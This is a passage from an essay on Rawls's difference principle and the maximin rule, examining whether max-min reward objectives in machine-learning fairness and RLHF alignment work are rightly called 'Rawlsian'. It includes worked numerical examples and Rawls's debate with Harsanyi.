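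*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) keeps the focus on the worst-off but applies it to individual conduct. In its simulations, agents forage for berries and receive a bonus of 0.4 for improving the lowest level of well-being in their society and a penalty of 0.4 for passing up a chance to do so. Rawls proposed the difference principle for institutions, and a person living under just institutions need not make each choice by it.

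A second group of papers claims that Rawls derived the formula from the maximin rule. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, writes that Rawls's arguments "apply Wald's maximin principle to derive the egalitarian welfare". Abraham Wald was a statistician who studied the rule in the 1930s and 1940s. Cousins turns the original position into a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then makes the designer live in it as its worst-off inhabitant. The designer's best strategy is to make the lowest utility as high as possible.

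The result depends on how much power the opponent has. If the opponent had to place the designer by a fair lottery, the designer would maximise average utility instead. Cousins weakens the opponent in several ways to get less extreme rules, partly to answer the complaint that Rawls was too risk-averse. The paper also notes that the minimum formula follows from axioms about transfers between people, with no uncertainty involved.

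Mongin and Pivato agree with Cousins about the argument from the original position, in which they say Rawls "deduced" the social criterion from the rule for choice under uncertainty. But they add that he also defended the principle directly, without the original position. This matters for the label because the direct defense might support a "Rawlsian" objective even if Harsanyi's attack on the maximin rule succeeds.

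The third use equates the difference principle with the choice people would make in ignorance. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) proposes judging search engines and recommender systems by their worst results as well as their average. It attributes to Rawls the view that people who don't know which utility they will receive will rationally prefer the allocation with the best worst outcome, and continues, "This is referred to as the difference principle". That is a mistake, because the difference principle is a standard for economic institutions, and a claim about what people would choose in ignorance is at most one reason for accepting it.

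The mistake does little damage to Diaz's proposal, which has other support. Librarians' codes of ethics, for example, often call for equal access to information, which a system that fails some users completely does not provide. The bigger problem is the formula itself, which compares systems by their worst results. When Diaz applied it to the entries in one search competition, 83% of them tied, because most systems fail completely on some query, so Diaz recommends leximin instead.

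*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) uses "Rawlsian" as more than shorthand but stops short of a claim about Rawls's reasoning. It says the minimum formula follows from "the Rawlsian theory of justice", which it describes as mainly concerned with the utility of the worst-off individual. Rawls, however, measured how well off people are by primary goods, not utility. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a technical paper on training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place, is more exact. It states the difference principle almost in Rawls's words and explains it as a limit on differences in material distribution.

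The formula has been easy to carry from field to field because it works for any set of comparable numbers:

| Work | Who or what can be worst off | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mongin and Pivato | A member of society | Resources, such as income |
| Echenique and colleagues | A patient | Chance of survival |
| *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* | A subgroup of the population | A classifier's error |
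| *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* | A simulated agent | Well-being in the simulation |
| Diaz | A search query or a user | Quality of the results |

### Rawls in alignment research

Few papers on training models from human feedback call the minimum Rawlsian. The clearest example, which predates MaxMin-RLHF, is *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that people with different political opinions could accept. Small groups of British participants wrote their views on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted 16 statements for each group, and a reward model predicted how far each participant would agree with each one. A welfare function combined the predictions for each statement into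 a score, and the system chose the statement with the highest score.

The researchers used the family of averages described earlier, which runs from the ordinary average to the minimum. They call the minimum "max-min or Rawlsian", and it selects the statement that the most dissenting member likes best. Suppose three participants would rate one statement 6, 6 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 4. The first statement has the higher average, 4.67 to 4, but the second has the higher minimum, 4 to 2.

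The label "Rawlsian" is mostly shorthand, though Bakker and colleagues also say that Rawls argued for the welfare function that is best for a group's worst-off member. They apply the formula to individuals, so their version is closer to the egalitarian rule than max-min over group rewards is. For simplicity, they assume that one person's predicted agreement is comparable with another's.

In their experiment, they compared several functions and found no reliable differences in either the average or the lowest agreement rating. One possible reason is that the same few statements, out of only 16, did well under every function. The result gives no evidence that the "Rawlsian" setting helped the people it was meant to help, though it doesn't show that max-min is ineffective for training a model.

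Chakraborty and colleagues cite this work as an example of combining several learned rewards, so they could have borrowed its label, but they chose "egalitarian" instead. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which studies how to learn from several parties with different preferences, uses the same term. It finds that the egalitarian, utilitarian and Nash functions can all be learned at the same statistical rate. Developers would therefore choose among them mainly by what they want to achieve for the parties, and a label that suggests a justification could influence that choice. Mukherjee and colleagues, who improved on MaxMin-RLHF, describe its aim as group fairness.

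*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), a study of how people think a group should settle its disagreements, lists a "Rawlsian lexical minimum" among the possible methods of combining preferences, but leaves it out of the main experiments because it has counter-intuitive implications. Those experiments compare the utilitarian sum with the Nash product.

Alignment research also draws on Rawls for ideas unrelated to the worst off. *Justice After Identity* (2026) recommends his method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their moral judgments, general principles and background theories until these fit together. The paper treats human preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard. A developer following this advice would ask whether a group's preferences were reasonable before training a model to satisfy them. Max-min has no such step. If the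 worst-served group prefers insulting answers, training pushes the model towards them until another group's reward becomes the lowest.

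## What the difference principle says, and why Rawls refused to call it maximin

A developer who trains a model by max-min follows one rule, which is to raise the lowest group reward. The difference principle is one of several rules in Rawls's theory, and a society applies it only after satisfying the others.

### The order of the principles

Rawls gives his final statement in §46 of *A Theory of Justice*. In order of priority, it requires that:

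1. everyone has an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that all can enjoy together;
2. social and economic inequalities attach only to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity;
3. those inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, which is the difference principle.

Rawls combines the difference principle and fair equality of opportunity in a single "second principle." He lists the difference principle first, but fair opportunity has priority. The difference principle is also limited by the requirement that each generation save its fair share for the next.

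Rawls gives a list of basic liberties, which includes the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech, conscience and assembly, protection from assault and arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property. He leaves out the right to own factories and other means of production, and freedom of contract in the laissez-faire sense. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, have the same prospects whatever class they were born into, so removing legal barriers is not enough.

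Suppose a country can choose among three sets of institutions. Under the first, everyone can vote, positions are open to all on fair terms, and unskilled workers earn 20. Under the second, unskilled workers lose the vote, and a government that no longer needs their votes adopts policies that raise their earnings to 24. Under the third, everyone can vote but the highest offices are reserved for certain families, whose experience in governing raises unskilled workers' earnings to 22. If we only maximise the lowest earnings, we choose the second. Rawls's order of priority rules out the second because it violates equal liberty and the third because it violates fair opportunity, which leaves the first.

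Assigning a numerical value to liberty would not reproduce this result. If the vote were worth 1 unit of earnings, the first set of institutions would score 21 and the second would still score 24. A higher value for the vote would reverse the ranking, but a large enough rise in earnings under the second set could always reverse it again. Rawls permits a basic liberty to be limited only for the sake of liberty itself, and a less than equal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it.

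The third set of institutions resembles rule by a hereditary class, which, on Rawls's reading, Edmund Burke and Hegel defended as serving the whole society. Rawls replies that even if everyone benefits, including the poorest, defenders of the class's privileges would still have to show that abolishing them would leave the disadvantaged with even fewer opportunities.

Rawls also had a version of his theory without this order, which he called the general conception. It requires an equal distribution of all social values, including liberty and opportunity, unless an unequal one benefits everyone. In the 1971 text, he describes it as "simply the difference principle applied to all primary goods". It allows people to give up some liberty for enough wealth, but Rawls thought such exchanges were defensible only where social conditions prevent people from exercising their liberties effectively. An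 objective that maximises the minimum of a single measure is closer to this general conception than to the difference principle ranked below liberty and opportunity.

Max-min over group rewards applies no prior principles, so it allows insulting answers if the lowest-scoring group prefers them. The drift penalty in MaxMin-RLHF limits how far training can move the model toward such answers, but a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it. A developer who wanted something like Rawls's order could first exclude every model that fails certain requirements and then apply max-min to the rest. The developer would have to justify those requirements separately, because the raters' choices would not supply them.

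The order also reflects how confident Rawls was in each part of his theory. In a preface dated 1990, he wrote that the case for the difference principle was "less evident" than the case for the two prior principles and would probably never be as strong. He thought his theory would achieve its primary aim even if people replaced the difference principle with average utility, as long as they kept the prior principles. The max-min objective therefore resembles the part of the theory that Rawls thought hardest to establish.

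### The two-group curve

In §13 Rawls draws a curve for a society with two groups. The horizontal axis shows the expectations of a typical member of the better-off group, and the vertical axis shows those of a typical member of the worse-off group. Both axes use an index of primary goods. The curve starts where everyone has an equal share, rises to a peak and then falls.

Rawls's curve has no numbers on it. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, reads its points as the results of different rates of redistributive tax. At the start of the curve, taxes are so high that both groups have the same income, and few people have a reason to train for skilled work. As the rate falls, production grows. The figures below are invented to fit this reading, and the two groups are equal in size.

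| Redistributive tax | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High | 18 | 15 | 16.5 |
| Moderate | 28 | 19 | 23.5 |
| Low | 38 | 16 | 27 |
| Very low | 44 | 8 | 26 |

Each tax cut down to the moderate rate benefits both groups. The difference principle selects the moderate rate because the worse-off group gets 19, the most it gets under any of the five rates. A further cut to the low rate gives the better-off group 10 more and the worse-off group 3 less. The average still rises, so a utilitarian would choose the low rate. Restricted utility also selects it if 16 is above the guaranteed minimum. The very low rate is best only for the better-off group.

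A society can change more than its taxes. In his 1990 preface, Rawls said the difference principle shows its full force in a property-owning democracy or a liberal socialist society, where citizens generally have productive assets and training from the start. He contrasted these societies with a welfare state that lets wealth concentrate and then compensates people with low incomes at the end of each period.

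Choosing the row with the highest minimum from the five rows finds the same peak, but it doesn't capture why the curve rises. Rawls supposes that better prospects for entrepreneurs encourage them to do things that improve the prospects of workers, and he calls the result a contribution by one group to the other. The rewards in a max-min objective need not be connected in this way. In the film case, whatever one group gained the other lost, so the available models formed a straight line with no rising stretch, and max-min divided the reward equally. When a model learned to write reviews that were both positive and short, both groups could gain, but their gains came from the same change in the model, and the majority's higher reward did not cause the minority's.

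The curve also stays below the line of equality, so the same group is worse off at every point after the start. Rawls can therefore say that his principle doesn't need an accurate comparison of benefits between people. He only needs to identify the least favoured person and find out which arrangement that person would rationally prefer. In max-min training, however, the lowest-scoring group may change from one round to the next, so the developer has to compare the groups' reward levels to find out which is lowest.

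### Schemes that fall short of the peak

Rawls sorts arrangements by whether the advantages of the better off help or harm the worst off:

- In a perfectly just scheme, no change in the expectations of the better off could improve those of the worst off. The moderate tax is an example.
- A scheme is "just throughout" if lowering the expectations of the better off would also lower those of the worst off, although the maximum lies further on. The high tax fits this description.
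- A scheme is unjust if some of the higher expectations are excessive, so that lowering them would help the worst off. Under the low tax, reducing the better-off group from 38 to 28 would raise the other group from 16 to 19.

A rule that compares only the worst-off group's income ranks the low tax above the high tax, because 16 is more than 15. Rawls's remarks suggest the opposite ranking. He says that, other things equal, it seems a greater fault for the better off to gain at the expense of the worst off than for a society to stop short of the best scheme while everyone is still gaining. His reason is that the wider gap between classes violates mutual advantage and democratic equality. He doesn't turn this into a full ranking and declines to measure degrees of injustice, so it's not clear how much extra income for the worst off would make up for the fault.

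This could matter in training, which rarely ends exactly at the optimum. One imperfect model might give two groups rewards of 18 and 15, while another might give them 38 and 16. Max-min would prefer the second model. To apply Rawls's distinction, a developer would also have to know whether some other model could raise the lower reward by reducing the higher one, which can't be determined from the two rewards alone.

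Rawls also has to defend stopping at the peak, since the low tax produces a higher average and leaves both groups better off than equality does. In his later work, he imagined people starting from equality and agreeing to move along the curve as long as everyone gains. They stop at the peak because beyond it one group can gain only if the other loses.

Otsuka objects that the points on the curve are alternatives, and a society has no reason to consider high taxes before low ones. If it moves directly from equality to the low tax, both groups gain, with the better-off group going from 10 to 38 and the worse-off group from 10 to 16. If it then treats the low tax as its starting point, a move to the moderate rate would leave the better-off group 10 worse off, so a rule that allows only mutual gains would forbid it. People following that rule would stop at whichever efficient arrangement they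 happened to consider first.

This is a good objection to the step-by-step argument, but it doesn't refute the principle. Otsuka accepts that the peak is the only point where the better off don't gain at the expense of the worse off, so long as the same people are worse off throughout. He also thinks a different argument, based on how much better or worse off particular individuals could have been, can support the principle. Max-min compares all the available models at once and doesn't depend on a route, so its defenders can't use Rawls's imagined journey to explain why the peak is the right place to stop.

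### Groups in the middle

With three or more groups, a gain for the lowest group might leave those in between worse off. Rawls hoped this would seldom happen in a just society. He called inequalities chain-connected if any advantage that raises the expectations of the lowest position also raises those of every position between the lowest and the highest. For example, if higher expectations for entrepreneurs benefit unskilled workers, they also benefit semi-skilled workers.

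Rawls gives two reasons for thinking chain connection often holds. The basic structure serves certain interests that everyone shares, and its offices are open to all. If the powers of judges and legislators improve the situation of the less favoured, they probably improve that of citizens generally. But the difference principle doesn't depend on chain connection. Suppose a reform changes the expectations of three groups from 20, 15 and 9 to 26, 11 and 10. The middle group loses 4, but the principle still favours the reform because the lowest group gains 1.

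Chain connection concerns only what happens to those in the middle when those at the bottom gain. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, defend it against the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought it clearly false. They say he misread it as claiming that gains at the top always reach the bottom.

Shenoy and Martin also correct Rawls's 1971 claim that, where chain connection holds and every change affects every group's expectations, the difference principle has the same practical consequences as maximising average utility. Suppose expectations could go from 20, 12 and 8 to 26, 14 and 9, and then to 40, 16 and 8.5. The middle group gains whenever the lowest does, so chain connection holds. The difference principle favours the second arrangement, but the third has the highest average utility. Shenoy and Martin allow that Rawls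 may have meant only the stretch where everyone gains. In his revised text, he claims only that the consequences are "somewhat similar".

Shenoy and Martin also describe the principle, for two groups, as selecting the most equal of the efficient arrangements, meaning those where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the tax example, the moderate, low and very low rates are efficient, and the gaps between the groups are 9, 22 and 36, so the principle again selects the moderate rate. They prove that the two descriptions also agree for any number of groups if chain connection holds and inequality is measured as the gap between the highest and the lowest.

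Without chain connection, the difference principle can select an arrangement other than the most equal efficient one. The reform that changed expectations from 20, 15 and 9 to 26, 11 and 10 widens the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups from 11 to 16. If these were the only two arrangements available, both would be efficient and the original would be more equal, but the difference principle would select the reform because it raises the lowest expectation from 9 to 10.

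Like the difference principle, max-min training gives no weight to the middle group, but it lacks Rawls's reasons for expecting that group to gain. Suppose one model gives three groups of raters rewards of 5, 4 and 1, and another gives them 5, 1.2 and 1.1. If the drift penalties are equal, max-min selects the second model, although the middle group loses 2.8 and the lowest gains only 0.1. Groups with conflicting tastes may share few interests in how a model answers, so a change that pleases one need not please another. The language-model experiments in the MaxMin-RLHF paper compared two groups at a time, so they couldn't show how often a middle group loses in this way.

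Rawls considers a similar objection in the 1971 text. He admits that it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He answers that the principle isn't meant for such abstract possibilities. He argues that in a competitive economy with open positions and widespread education, raising the expectations of the better off keeps improving those of the worst off, up to a point, and extreme inequalities tend to shrink. The prior principles help bring this about. Even if he was right about economies, his answer doesn't carry over to the set of models a developer can train, because that set may well include options in which a tiny gain for one group means a large loss for another.

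### When the lowest group gains nothing

Rawls simplifies his principle by assuming that expectations are also close-knit, meaning that one person's cannot rise or fall without changing everyone else's. The curve therefore has no flat stretches. If the assumption fails, two arrangements can be equally good for the worst off but different for others.

For these cases Rawls states a "lexical difference principle", citing Sen. This is leximin applied to representative people in the basic structure, so if the worst off do equally well under two arrangements, the position of the second worst off decides between them. He didn't expect to need it. In the revised text he adds that when the better off stand to gain significantly, there will "surely be some way" to help the less advantaged too.

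Sen and the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Derek Parfit read Rawls's difference principle as leximin. Boyer (2024) disagrees in *On The Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle*. Suppose two groups go from 2 and 3 to 2 and 5. If only the worst-off group counts, the two states rank equally, because that group has 2 in both. Leximin ranks the second state higher because the other group has more. In Boyer's view, the difference principle ranks the first higher, because everyone who takes part in producing the gains should benefit from them. He therefore breaks ties by choosing the smaller inequality.

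The text of §13 supports both readings. In Boyer's favour, Rawls says that an inequality is permissible only if lowering it would make the worse off even worse off, and lowering 5 to 3 does the other group no harm. Rawls also says that an equal distribution is preferable unless another distribution makes both people better off. But the only rule §13 gives for ties is the lexical version, which would allow raising 3 to 5. Boyer concedes that people behind the veil of ignorance would also accept this increase, since it could benefit them and could not hurt them. A later footnote that Boyer quotes favours his reading, because in it Rawls compares two schemes of cooperation whose peaks are equally good for the worse off and prefers the one that gives the better off less.

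Rawls thought that such ties wouldn't arise in practice. Boyer explains that a government can tax part of the gain and transfer it to the poorest. A developer can't do this with rewards. If a change improves answers for one group and makes no difference to another, the developer can't transfer any of the first group's gain to the second. Under the MaxMin-RLHF objective, the drift penalty would then break the tie in favour of whichever model stays closer to the reference model, regardless of what either group gains.

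### Why Rawls advised against the name

The formula's resemblance to the maximin rule was deliberate. In §26 of the 1971 text, Rawls suggests thinking of his two principles together as "the maximin solution to the problem of social justice". He adds in a footnote that the diagram he uses in §13 to illustrate the difference principle appears in a textbook by the economist William Baumol, in an account of rules for choice under uncertainty. Rawls took the diagram's L-shaped lines from a picture of the maximin rule.

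The 1971 version of §13 contains no warning about the name and closes instead with a remark about the general conception. Economists who took up the principle in the early 1970s therefore had a diagram from decision theory and the phrase "maximin solution", but no note distinguishing the maximin rule from the difference principle.

In his 1974 article for economists, Rawls began to distinguish the difference principle, which they were then using to study income taxes, from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. He promised to give reasons for the principle that were "completely independent" of that rule. But the article's title used "maximin", the word he later advised against.

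Rawls added the advice in a closing note to §13 when he revised the book for the German edition in February and March 1975. The note did not appear in English until 1999. In it, he writes that economists may wish to call the difference principle the maximin criterion, but that he has "carefully avoided this name". He did keep to "difference principle" in §13, but Shenoy and Martin list two articles from 1974 and one from 1978 in which he describes the principle as maximin.

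One of Rawls's reasons for not calling the difference principle "maximin" was that economists already used the word for a rule of choice, and he didn't want two such different things to share a name. The same reason counts against treating "maximin", "max-min" and "Rawlsian" as synonyms, but not against calling the training objective "max-min", which describes a calculation.

Rawls also called the difference principle "a very special criterion" because it applies to the basic structure of society and uses primary goods as its measure. The maximin formula specifies neither. A developer who says that a model satisfies the difference principle, rather than maximin, would therefore be claiming much more than that the model's lowest group reward is as high as possible.

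His last reason was that the name might wrongly suggest that the main argument for the principle assumes a very high aversion to risk. Rawls thought that many considerations in its favour had nothing to do with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* acknowledges that §26 may have given readers the impression that the maximin rule leads directly to the difference principle. Rawls later said that the rule alone can't justify the principle, because restricted utility also protects people from the intolerable outcomes that would make following the rule reasonable.

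## Whether choice behind a veil of ignorance supports the objective

A developer could borrow Rawls's original position without his difference principle. The chooser would be a person who will use a model but doesn't know which group of raters shares her tastes, so she can't favour her own group. If she would choose the model with the highest minimum reward across groups, that would be a reason to think max-min fair. But Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about how a sensible person would reason in her position.

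### When the maximin rule is reasonable

In §26 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that the maximin rule makes sense only in unusual situations, and he takes their three features from a 1965 book by the economist William Fellner:

1. The chooser has no reliable basis for estimating how likely each outcome is.
2. She cares little about getting more than the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

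Rawls gives an example in which the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, fails. One option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 2, the second option guarantees at least 0.5, and caution may be sensible. If n is 1,000, the rule still picks the second option, giving up a possible 1,000 to guarantee 0.001. Rawls agrees that following the rule becomes irrational at some point as n grows.

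Rawls argues that the original position has all three features to a high degree when the parties compare his two principles with the principle of average utility, which would arrange institutions to maximize average welfare. In *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, Rawls (2001) calls the best worst outcome the "guaranteeable level". In this comparison, that level is the situation of the least advantaged in a society that fully satisfies his principles. They have equal liberties and an adequate income, so the parties have little reason to gamble for more. The principle of average utility might let the society restrict the liberties of a small, weak minority if the majority gained enough.

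Rawls's main example is religious freedom. A party doesn't know whether the person he represents belongs to a majority or a minority faith. He could accept weaker protection for minority faiths, hoping that this person belongs to the majority and would gain. Rawls thinks that a party who took this chance would not understand what religious convictions mean to the people who hold them. The film case also has a majority, a minority and a chooser who doesn't know which group is hers, but she risks only a longer comment than she wanted.

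Mandle points out that Rawls did not simply stipulate that the parties would follow the maximin rule, which Rawls said would have been "no argument at all". In *Justice as Fairness* the parties are trustees for citizens whose aims they don't know. Rawls denies that the parties are unusually averse to uncertainty, so their caution comes from having to protect those citizens' interests.

Rawls adds that the parties are making an agreement, which is more demanding than a choice. Unlike a gambler, who can try to recover a loss, people who agree to principles of justice have to live by them permanently, whatever their place in society turns out to be. They therefore can't agree in good faith to principles that they might find impossible to honour. Rawls calls the difficulty of honouring such an agreement the strains of commitment.

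By 2001 Rawls no longer required all three conditions to hold fully. He thought the maximin rule was sensible if the alternatives really are intolerable, the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory, and the first condition holds at least in part. He gave the first condition a minor role to avoid the difficult questions it raises about probability.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

Harsanyi put people behind a similar veil and reached a different principle. Suppose a society has n members, whose utilities under some set of institutions are u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. A person who has the same chance, 1/n, of being each of them has an expected utility of

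(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

The right side is the society's average utility. If she is rational in the usual sense of maximising expected utility, she will therefore choose the institutions with the highest average.

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* gives two justifications for assuming that each party has an equal chance of occupying any position in society. One is the principle of indifference, which says that a person with no evidence should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The other is moral, because equal chances give everyone's interests the same weight. The moral justification doesn't depend on ignorance, so showing that the parties have no basis for assigning probabilities wouldn't refute it.

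In the film case, a person with an equal chance of being any rater has an 80% chance of liking the warm comment. She can expect a reward of about 1.74 from the model trained on the pooled reward and 1.1 from the max-min model, so she chooses the pooled model. But Harsanyi's argument supports averaging people's utilities rather than their choices, so this result doesn't justify ordinary RLHF in general.

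Harsanyi argues that a person following the maximin rule would turn down a job in Chicago because the plane there might crash. By the same reasoning, he says, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

Only one of Rawls's conditions holds for the traveller. A crash would be intolerable, but she can look up how often planes crash, and she cares a great deal about getting a better job than the one she is sure of. Rawls therefore accepts the example. He agrees with Harsanyi that using the maximin rule for all decisions would be irrational, and replies that he never proposed this. They disagree about whether the original position is special enough to make the rule useful.

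Harsanyi thinks choice behind a veil of ignorance does not support maximizing the worst-off group's outcome, because nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning were at least one half. In the same way, someone who follows the maximin rule acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain.

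The three models compared earlier, which gave two groups rewards of 2 and 2, 5 and 3, or 9 and 2.5, show how extreme this can be. Max-min selects the second, which gives each member of the first group 4 less than the third model does and each member of the second group 0.5 more. If a person behind the veil treats rewards as utilities, she should prefer the second model to the third only if she thinks her chance of being in the second group is above eight in nine. If the groups are equal in size, choosing the second model lowers her expected reward from 5.75 to 4.

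Rawls replies that a probability can justify a decision only if it has some basis in fact. The parties know general truths about psychology and politics, but they can't infer from these how likely their society is to be a democracy or a dictatorship, or how likely they are to hold any particular place in it.

Rawls also objects that the utilities in Harsanyi's average belong to people with different aims. Someone who doesn't know which of those aims she will have has no aims of her own by which to value the gamble as a whole. The objection is serious when the groups differ in taste, because the warm comment is worth 2.2 to a rater who likes warmth and nothing to one who likes brevity. But it also counts against max-min, which must compare the same two scores to find the lower one.

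### What the rule could not establish

Even if Rawls is right about probabilities, the maximin rule doesn't fully justify the difference principle. In *Justice as Fairness* he divides the parties' reasoning into two comparisons. The first compares his principles, taken together, with average utility. He thinks the maximin rule decisively supports equal basic liberties in this comparison, but he says it gives little support to the difference principle.

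In the second comparison, both options include the basic liberties and fair opportunity. One adds the difference principle, and the other adds restricted utility, which maximises average utility while guaranteeing a minimum. Since both options rule out the worst possibilities, the third condition fails, and Rawls doesn't use the rule. He calls his failure to explain this in *A Theory of Justice* "a serious fault".

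The rule does not settle the tax example. The moderate tax gave the two groups 28 and 19, and the low tax gave them 38 and 16. If 15 is enough for a decent life, a party who wants only to avoid disaster is safe under either tax. He needs another reason to refuse a change from the moderate tax to the low one, which lowers the worse-off group's share by 3 and raises the better-off group's by 10. Rawls offers three kinds of reason, and admits that the balance is more delicate than in the first comparison.

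The most important reason is reciprocity. Free and equal citizens start from an equal division of income and wealth, and they accept inequalities only on terms acceptable to those who gain least. The moderate tax meets this standard because the better-off group doesn't gain at the worse-off group's expense. Rawls adds that nobody deserves to have been born with more talent or into a richer family. People with these advantages may profit from them only in ways that also benefit the less lucky.

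Restricted utility requires the less advantaged to accept lower prospects for their whole lives so that people who already have more can gain. Rawls considers this an extreme demand. To accept it, the less advantaged would have to identify with the interests of the better off, and he thinks such sympathy is a much weaker motive than the wish to return a benefit.

The parties have no sense of fairness to appeal to, since they are only trying to do well for the people they represent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still have reason to care about reciprocity, even though restricted utility might leave the unlucky only moderately worse off, because they care about self-respect and about whether people will be able to live willingly under the principles.

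Publicity means everyone knows which principles govern their institutions. Citizens form their view of themselves partly from these principles, so a society that describes its members as equal partners should share income by a rule that fits that description. Publicity also favours rules that people can check. Rawls thinks calculations of average utility are so uncertain that citizens who lost by them would suspect the others of bad faith. The guaranteed minimum causes a similar problem, because "enough for a decent life" is vague and people will keep arguing about the amount.

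A conception of justice is stable if people come to support it by living under it. Rawls thinks people can fail to support their institutions in two ways. Some become resentful and are ready to resist, perhaps violently. Others withdraw, feeling that public life has nothing to do with them. He grants that a minimum covering basic needs may prevent resentment, but he doubts that it prevents withdrawal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to how little the poorest citizens of welfare states take part in politics.

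Under the difference principle, the better off are also more likely than the poor to press for new terms, because they would gain by moving past the peak of the curve and have more power to make that change. Rawls hopes they will hold back because they recognise how much they have already gained from the existing arrangement.

These arguments are plausible for a society, but they don't help a developer much. Reciprocity concerns people who produce something together, which groups of raters need not do. Publicity helps a little, since a developer can announce a max-min rule in one sentence. But users can't check learned rewards the way citizens can check incomes, so they would have to trust the developer about which group had the lowest reward.

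### A person who doesn't know her group

A developer might still return to the first comparison and argue that choosing between pooled rewards and max-min is like choosing between average utility and Rawls's principles. The three conditions would then have to hold for a person choosing a model without knowing her group.

The first is the easiest to test, because the developer often has the missing information. The clustering step in MaxMin-RLHF assigns every rater to a group, so the developer can count the members. If 80% are in one group, a person who knows only that she is one of the raters has an 80% chance of being in it. Rawls distinguishes risk, where probabilities rest on objective evidence such as relative frequencies, from uncertainty, where they don't. Her position is therefore closer to the traveller's than to that of the parties behind Rawls's veil.

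The count can be wrong, since raters may not resemble users and the clustering may have put some raters in the wrong group, but it still gives her a rough estimate. Suppose she can say only that between 60% and 90% of users like warm comments. Always giving the warm comment then has an expected reward between 1.32 and 1.98, which is higher than max-min's 1.1.

The second condition requires a minimum good enough that the person choosing cares little about getting more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the minimum that Rawls's principles provide as the all-purpose means, including income and wealth, that people need to pursue their interests and maintain their self-respect. By contrast, a group reward of 1.1 doesn't show whether the group is well served, because the zero of the reward scale is only a convention.

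A developer could use the reference model as a benchmark. In the larger experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, max-min improved on the original model for every group. But an improvement may not be enough, and the condition also requires that people care little about gaining more than that. In the film case, people who like warm comments would probably care whether they got them half the time or almost always.

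Rawls considers a diagram that expresses the second and third conditions in terms of utility. A person's utility climbs steeply as her situation improves towards the guaranteeable level, then bends sharply and becomes almost flat, so any loss below that level is terrible and further gains above it hardly matter. Expected reward has no such bend. If a model produces a person's favourite comment 10 percentage points more often, her expected reward rises by 0.22, whether she was getting that comment 10% or 50% of the time.

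The developer could add a bend, for instance by counting every point by which a group falls short of 1 ten times as much as a point above it. Always giving the warm comment then counts as very bad for the minority, and that model's average over all raters falls from 1.76 to −0.04. The model with the highest average now gives the warm comment about 55% of the time, which gives the majority 1.2 and the minority 1. The developer has come close to max-min's even mixture by averaging. The stronger the reason for thinking that low rewards are terrible, the less a developer needs a special rule to avoid them. Harsanyi made the same point generally, writing that the maximin rule is reasonable only where it leads to roughly the same choice as expected utility.

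Whether the third condition holds depends on what the groups disagree about. Most of the disagreements in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments concern style. A person who gets the wrong style loses some time or pleasure, whereas Rawls had in mind outcomes like slavery, serfdom and the loss of religious freedom.

Some disagreements about answers could be more serious. If a group of patients can't understand a model's instructions for taking a drug, they may take a dangerous dose. A model that most people find amusing might regularly demean a religious minority. But neither a low group reward nor the max-min formula distinguishes these cases from matters of style, because reward measures which answers a group prefers, not what happens to people who get the worse ones.

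### A thicker veil and higher stakes

A defender of max-min could reply that the person choosing a model perhaps shouldn't know the size of each group, since Rawls's parties don't. Without that knowledge, the first condition holds again.

It's hard to see why fairness requires keeping the probabilities from the parties. The veil exists to stop people from favouring themselves, and learning that 80% of raters are in one group and 20% in the other doesn't help a person do that if she doesn't know which group is hers. Rawls admits that leaving his parties without probabilities needs more justification, and he rests his main argument on the other two conditions.

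Hiding the shares also doesn't guarantee the result the defender wants. In the film case, a person who treats the two groups as equally likely expects a reward of 1.1 from every mixture of the two comments, because whatever one group gains the other loses. If she were even slightly cautious, she would choose the even mixture, which max-min also selects. But among the three models compared above, the one that gives rewards of 9 and 2.5 has the highest expected reward when the groups are equally likely, and max-min rejects it.

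Treating groups as equally likely also makes the expected reward depend on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose the clustering procedure splits the people who like warm comments into two groups with identical tastes. A person who treats all three groups as equally likely now has a two-in-three chance of liking warmth, and always giving the warm comment has an expected reward of 1.47, though no one's tastes have changed. Max-min still selects the even mixture, because duplicating a group can't lower the minimum. So someone who had no idea of the groups' sizes would have some reason to prefer max-min, though she could also ask how many people each group contains.

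Raising the stakes is a better reply, since it addresses the conditions that Rawls relied on. Suppose a hospital uses a model to explain prescriptions to two groups of patients, and tests with patients show that a group whose reward is below zero often misunderstands the dose. The available models give the groups these rewards:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average, if the groups are equal in size |
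|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
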